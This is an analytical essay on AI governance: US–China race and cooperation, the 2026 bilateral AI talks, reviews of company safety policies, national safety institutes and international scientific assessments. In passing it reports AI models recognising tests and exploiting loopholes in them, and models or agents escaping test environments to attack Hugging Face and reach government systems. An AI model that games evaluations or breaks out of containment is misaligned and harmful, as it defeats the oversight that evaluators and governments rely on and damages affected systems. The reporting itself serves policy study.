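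Amodei and Ó hÉigeartaigh would both start with the allies, but Amodei would have them use the time to get ahead, while Ó hÉigeartaigh would have them learn how to test models. Ó hÉigeartaigh's main reason for rejecting a race, which he gives in the RUSI essay, is that a "race to the bottom" between the leading nations is the most direct path to losing control of AGI. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, once paid for a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America had to win "the AI War". Yet Wang also co-wrote a warning, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that officials in such a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind.

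Rendall and colleagues add that the lead-first plan assumes China would not start a preventive war as the United States approached superintelligence. It also assumes that Washington would use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration wants to. These are good objections to relying on a lead, but a lead could still be useful, and a government could reasonably want both a lead and a way to talk to Beijing.

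### Whether China is trying to build AGI

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue that China is not racing towards AGI as hard as it can. If it were, restraint by the United States would let it win. They say that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, that its leaders have not made it a national priority, and that the state's real aim is to spread AI through the economy. Transformer adds that the government's main AI plan never mentions AGI, and that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a serious state-led project would need.

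But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. China's five-year plan, published in March 2026, says the country will "explore development paths" for general AI, although the Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose" AI and sounds less momentous. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, attributes China's strategy partly to its strengths in industry and data, and Liu notes that Chinese companies have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If China's restraint is largely due to these shortages, it might not last once they ease.

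Chinese models have also improved since he and Loke wrote. *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (Kynge, 2026) describes them as catching up with their American rivals. That makes the competition between companies fiercer, but it is not evidence of a state project to reach AGI. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still found that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence.

In November 2026 Chinese President Xi Jinping urged the United States and China to deal with AI's security risks and keep humans in control of it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). This supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that there is an appetite in China for cooperation on risk. It doesn't show whether China wants AGI, since a government can call for human control over a technology it is also trying to build.

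### Whether its safety bodies have authority

Talks with Chinese safety experts are much less useful if the experts can't influence Chinese companies. CnAISDA is the obvious counterpart for foreign institutes. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say leading Chinese scientists and policy specialists launched it with government support. In the RUSI essay, Ó hÉigeartaigh says it brings together several testing centres in Beijing and Shanghai. At its launch in Paris, it proposed a framework for international cooperation against substantial AI risks.

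That record consists of meetings and proposals. No evidence has turned up that CnAISDA has made a company change or delay a model, or that it has the power to. He and Loke show that China has a body willing to talk, which answers the American claim that nobody there discusses risk, but it is still unknown whether that body can deliver anything it agrees to.

A national law could give such a body real powers. He and Loke report that China's government had been working on a general AI law since mid-2023, and that a 2024 Party resolution proposed an "AI security oversight system". But they say China still lacks a broad, foundational law on AI, and they don't give a date for the new one or describe the powers it would create.

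In July 2026 China also formed its own international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, as reported in The Irish Times' *China makes its latest play to become dominant player in AI* (2026). Its exclusion from the Western network of institutes has not kept it out of AI governance. China would probably have wanted its own organisation even if the network had included it, since Xi Jinping announced his Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, before the network existed.

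### Whether cooperation gives away an advantage

Some of the advantage is already lost because, as a Lawfare critique of the race idea points out, companies quickly copy AI knowledge and distil it by training one model on the outputs of another. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) found that American and Chinese academics were still cooperating significantly, and some companies were too, while the two governments did little together. Discussing published safety research adds almost nothing to what each side can already learn.

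Cooperation becomes riskier as it gets more practical. A warning that a model has caused a serious incident reveals little about how to build one, but a detailed test for bioweapons skills reveals more because it shows what a dangerous model can do. Ó hÉigeartaigh's suggestion that governments share ways of making models resistant to attack is the hardest to assess, because better-protected Chinese models would be safer from criminals but also easier for China to deploy and harder for American intelligence agencies to penetrate. He doesn't say what he thinks governments shouldn't share, and Amodei's supporters would want to know before any talks went beyond warnings.

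### The talks of 2026

In the RUSI essay he wrote that agreement between the AI powers might seem nearly impossible, but that this could change quickly, and that a major security incident with a powerful model might draw attention to the risks. In spring 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, was still writing that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard. By September he was negotiating with China about AI.

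Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. The two countries proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). Within a week Trump and Xi agreed to a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The White House said the leaders had simply agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

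The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting, and in Shenzhen Trump restated his opposition to global AI rules. Two days before the meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

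These talks support his choice of subject. Lim and Kok's experts, much like him, saw the best prospects in shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity. He was wrong about the route, since Washington and Beijing dealt with each other directly, alongside their trade negotiations. No allied group or Singaporean go-between appears in the accounts. The talks also count against the strongest version of his argument about the race narrative. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", yet he agreed to a dialogue. The narrative evidently doesn't prevent a first agreement, though the new chip limits suggest that rivalry will restrict how far the two sides go.

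It is less clear that an incident brought the governments together. In July 2026 an AI model was at the centre of an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3, WAICO* (2026) called what the model did the most important news of the week, ahead of the quarrel between Washington and Beijing over whose models the world should use. The alert system proposed two months later was designed for incidents, so the timing fits his prediction. But in the spring Transformer had already cited a Wall Street Journal report that the two governments were considering official AI talks led by Bessent. The incident therefore can't have been what first made them consider talking, though it may have given them something more specific to discuss.

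## Who should check the companies: safety institutes and the international scientific report

An alert system for AI incidents only helps after something has gone wrong. Ó hÉigeartaigh also wants outsiders to examine the companies and their models beforehand. He took part in a small exercise of this kind just before the Bletchley summit.

### The 2023 review of company policies

On 27 October 2023, six leading AI companies published their safety policies at the British government's request. The same day, the government published a paper listing 42 practices in nine categories. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the policies with this list. Fifteen researchers took part, including forecasters, specialists in regulation and people who work on the security of language models. For each practice, they gave a company 2 points if its policy met the standard, 1 if it possibly did and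 0 if it did not, so a perfect score was 84. At least two people checked each score.

| Company | Score | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Checks on training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | No published plan yet for handling more dangerous models |
| Microsoft | 75% | Referred to OpenAI's unfinished plan |
| OpenAI | 74% | Had not yet published that plan |
| Amazon | 58% | Reporting on models and sharing information |
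| Meta | 48% | Securing its models and preventing misuse |

Anthropic's 82% is 69 points out of 84. Because a "maybe" earned half marks, the reviewers aren't quite right to describe this as meeting 82% of the practices. A company could score 69 points by clearly meeting 34 practices and getting a "maybe" on one more, or by clearly meeting only 27 and getting a "maybe" on the other 15.

None of the six companies followed the practice of inviting outsiders to assess its training data and sharing what its own data audits found. None had prepared properly for the worst cases of misuse, for instance by being ready to withdraw a model quickly. The reviewers found all six weak on sharing information with governments. All six followed the practice of doing research on AI safety, which the reviewers took as a sign that the government had worded that practice too loosely.

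The work took only a few days, and the reviewers invited criticism and published their spreadsheet so that readers could change the scores. A bigger limitation is that they scored what the companies had written rather than what they did, so a company with a well-written policy that its staff ignored would have scored well. Anthropic lost points on data because it seemed to have thought the question was only about users' data, so readers can learn little from that score about how it chose its training data.

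The standard was also less firm than the review implies. In the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, officials called the 42 practices a point of reference rather than mandatory policy, and said that best practices for frontier AI did not yet exist.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an indefinite pause on progress towards AGI, was harsher. In its *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, Nate Soares wrote that he would give all six companies an F. He ranked them in nearly the same order as the Cambridge group, with Anthropic first and Amazon and Meta last. But he was judging whether the policies would keep people safe, whereas the Cambridge group had checked them against the government's list.

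Soares thought most of the government's requests were fine but that independent risk assessment was "glaringly missing". He wanted a panel of actuaries to estimate how dangerous each company was, so that nobody had to rely on the company's own assessment. He also wanted governments to plan what they would do if tests showed that a leading company could not safely continue and smaller groups were close behind. The argument for independent assessment holds even if one doesn't share his fear of extinction. Ó hÉigeartaigh asked for something similar that week, when he called for academics, civil society and governments to oversee the companies' policies.

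### What later assessments found

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, came closer to checking what companies do. They turned companies' promises to the White House into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that 16 companies had kept those promises. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Companies may have good reasons to keep their security arrangements secret, so those that scored zero may still have protected their weights.

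The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) graded nine companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Meta, which was last in the Cambridge review, came fourth. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the grades don't certify how safely any particular model behaves in use.

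The institute has campaigned for a pause, so its low grades are no surprise. The panel's more useful finding, reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to stop development if their systems became too dangerous. In 2023 the Cambridge reviewers had made it a particular priority for companies to publish plans setting out which risks they would watch for and when they would slow down or pause. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated such a plan in 2025. Four of the most important companies have since loosened the part about stopping, which supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning in 2023 against relying on companies to regulate themselves.

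### What he thinks testing can do

Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks governments need to test frontier models, but in a 2023 comment he called evaluation a "nascent area of work" that was not yet robust enough to show what these systems can do or to anticipate the harm they might cause. He thought safety guarantees were exceptionally hard to give for systems that can take many kinds of action in open-ended environments. A hospital can test a program that reads X-rays on thousands of X-rays, but nobody can list in advance everything that an AI agent with internet access will encounter or be asked to do. He added that researchers had not fully defined key parts of alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

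He asked governments and companies to work with academic and civil society groups on better methods, and to give those groups resources. His own programme might benefit, but the request was reasonable because the Cambridge reviewers had only public documents and could say nothing about the models themselves.

Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise when they are being tested and find loopholes in the tests, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. They also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release tests don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be once it is in use.

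Tests can also cause harm. In 2026, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, OpenAI's cybersecurity models escaped a closed testing environment, connected to the internet and attacked the Hugging Face platform. A check just before release would have come too late. In his 2023 essay for the University of Cambridge, Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed regulators with the expertise and power to intervene throughout development, and the incident is a good argument for them. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee list ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework, including weak controls on training, containment and companies' internal use of unreleased models.

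In 2023 he could point to early moves in this direction, such as President Biden's new executive order, which is no longer in force. The order went some way towards making companies evaluate their models and share safety tests with the federal government.

### The institutes since 2025

By 2025 he was giving the main role to the safety institutes. In his RUSI essay he wrote that Britain and the United States had the strongest technical expertise on AI security, in their institutes, universities and think tanks, and were home to most of the leading companies trying to build AGI. He proposed that the two countries test models together and help companies strengthen their safety frameworks before allies joined. This was milder than his 2023 proposal, since an institute that helps a company improve its framework can't order it to stop. He doesn't say in the essay who should have that power.

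The British institute has done much of what he hoped for. It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended. In a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the minister said the new name better reflected the team's focus, which had always been serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The minister added that bias and freedom of speech were not central to the institute's work, that the department would handle bias elsewhere, and that the institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* took that partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence, which AI Now regards as a security risk in itself.

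The narrower remit suits the separate safety track he was about to propose. It also carries the danger he had warned about in 2023, that extreme risks would draw attention away from present harms, although that depends on whether the rest of the department addresses those harms.

By the end of 2025 the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 frontier models. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Mythos, a model Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its hacking abilities, according to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

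The American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is much smaller than the British one. News Times puts its funding at about $10 million for 2026, compared with £360 million in government funding for the British institute. The British figure may cover several years, so the gap in annual spending is probably narrower than it looks. The gap is still a problem for Ó hÉigeartaigh's plan, because most of the companies he wants tested are American.

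The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, and Britain became its coordinator. The members met in Seoul in 2026 and published a document on good practice in evaluation, as described in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

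Agreeing on how to measure models is useful groundwork, especially given how immature Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the methods were, but it falls well short of allies jointly testing models before release.

### Whether goodwill is enough

The main objection to relying on these institutes is that companies can deny them access to models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, think the British institute has been highly effective, but they point out that it has no legal power to make a company share a model. They cite a September 2026 Politico report that the White House had asked frontier companies to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute got its access back after 17 days.

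The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar view in November. The MPs praised the institute's work but said that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action if the institute and a company disagreed about whether a model was safe.

Other countries have the same weakness. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 23 legal and policy provisions that set up safety institutes, testing toolkits and similar arrangements but impose no requirements.

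Ó hÉigeartaigh has made no known reply to the events of September. The nearest he has come to one is his 2023 call for regulators with legal powers, in which he said national bodies would be vital "especially in the countries housing frontier AI developers". Their location matters because British law has limited power over American companies. Britain could require a company to hand over a model before selling it there, but an American company whose own government had told it to wait would have to disobey one of the two governments. The dispute also hurt the partnership that was meant to be the first step of his 2025 plan. He had expected a narrow focus on security to make American support easier to get, but Washington held up the testing of frontier models, even though that is among the most narrowly focused parts of the work.

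The voluntary approach has some merit. The AI Security Institute attributes companies' cooperation to the rigour of its tests, and CEPA says the staff it hired from leading AI companies helped build trust. Companies might be less open with a regulator that could punish them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute should rely less on early access and do more work that doesn't depend on it, such as developing Inspect, its free testing software, which several other national institutes already use. This would make the institute more secure, but it wouldn't allow anyone to examine a dangerous model before release.

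The British government seems to have decided that it needs more than goodwill. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that in October 2026 the government proposed a new clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This proposal is closer to what Ó hÉigeartaigh asked for in 2023 than anything in his 2025 essay.

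### The International AI Safety Report

A scientific report needs much less cooperation from companies, because its writers can work from published evidence. Ó hÉigeartaigh counts the International AI Safety Report among Bletchley's achievements, partly because it gave governments a way to build agreement about frontier risks. Bengio and colleagues list him among the informal reviewers of the 2026 edition.

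More than 30 people wrote that edition under Bengio. Staff from the AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, ran the process. Outside specialists commented on early drafts, then senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and a panel of experts reviewed the full text. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of the panel, but the writers had the final say. They made no policy recommendations.

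China is on the published list of countries that nominated experts. The United States isn't, though many researchers at American institutions worked on the report. The institutes' network includes the United States but not China, so the report may be a better foundation for anyone who wants the two countries to share an understanding of the risks.

The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025. Bengio and colleagues found that criminals and groups linked to states were using AI in cyberattacks, and that several companies had added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They judged that current systems could not yet escape human control in a way that left people no clear means of regaining it, but were improving at relevant skills such as working on their own. They say policymakers face an "evidence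 dilemma" because acting early could produce bad rules, while waiting for proof could allow serious harm.

That judgement about control soon needed updating. By November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was describing AI agents that had broken out of test environments and got into government systems. These incidents were not a permanent loss of control, but a yearly report would have taken months to cover them.

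### The two-report plan and the UN panel

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) came out of a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford. Ó hÉigeartaigh was one of its 24 authors, who did not all agree with every point, so he may not share every view in it. They argue that no single body can produce an assessment that is fast, rigorous and acceptable to the whole world. Involving more governments makes the findings more legitimate, but it also delays them and makes them easier to water down.

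They therefore recommended two reports. The UN would produce a broad one, covering benefits as well as risks, with governments closely involved. They modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where 195 governments approve the summary line by line and a full report takes five to seven years. Independent scientists would produce the other at least once a year, covering only the risks of advanced AI. The UN could draw on the scientists' work but could not delay it.

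The second report needed a permanent host, and the study considered three candidates. The OECD had experience but was too exclusive, and the International Science Council, a worldwide federation of scientific bodies, lacked dependable funding. The study rated the third candidate, the institutes' network, as poor at including the rest of the world but strong at withstanding political disputes, because it was small and technical. Its view on political disputes looks optimistic after the events of 2026. The report has not moved to any of the three, and the British institute still helps to run it.

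All 193 UN member states have set up their own AI panel, and its 40 researchers published their first assessment on 1 July 2026, according to Finlay (2026) in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition of the international scientific report, partly to avoid duplicating the panel's work. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, and kept to risks at the frontier of AI. Pouget and colleagues wanted this division of subjects.

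The UN panel works differently from their proposal. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* describes it as a group of experts who write an independent report every year. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a purely scientific process at the UN might dilute the content on AI risks without winning the political support that comes from governments negotiating the text. But a panel that reports every year can keep up with AI far better than one that takes five years. It also lets countries outside the existing groups take part. AEI cites a World Economic Forum finding that 118 countries belonged to no significant international initiative on AI governance.

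Neither report can easily use information that companies keep private, including much of the best data on their newest models. Pouget and colleagues suggested that trusted intermediaries could collect this data, remove sensitive details and pass it on to scientists, and thought the safety institutes were well placed to do this. But without a legal right of access, an institute can only pass on what a company has agreed to show it.
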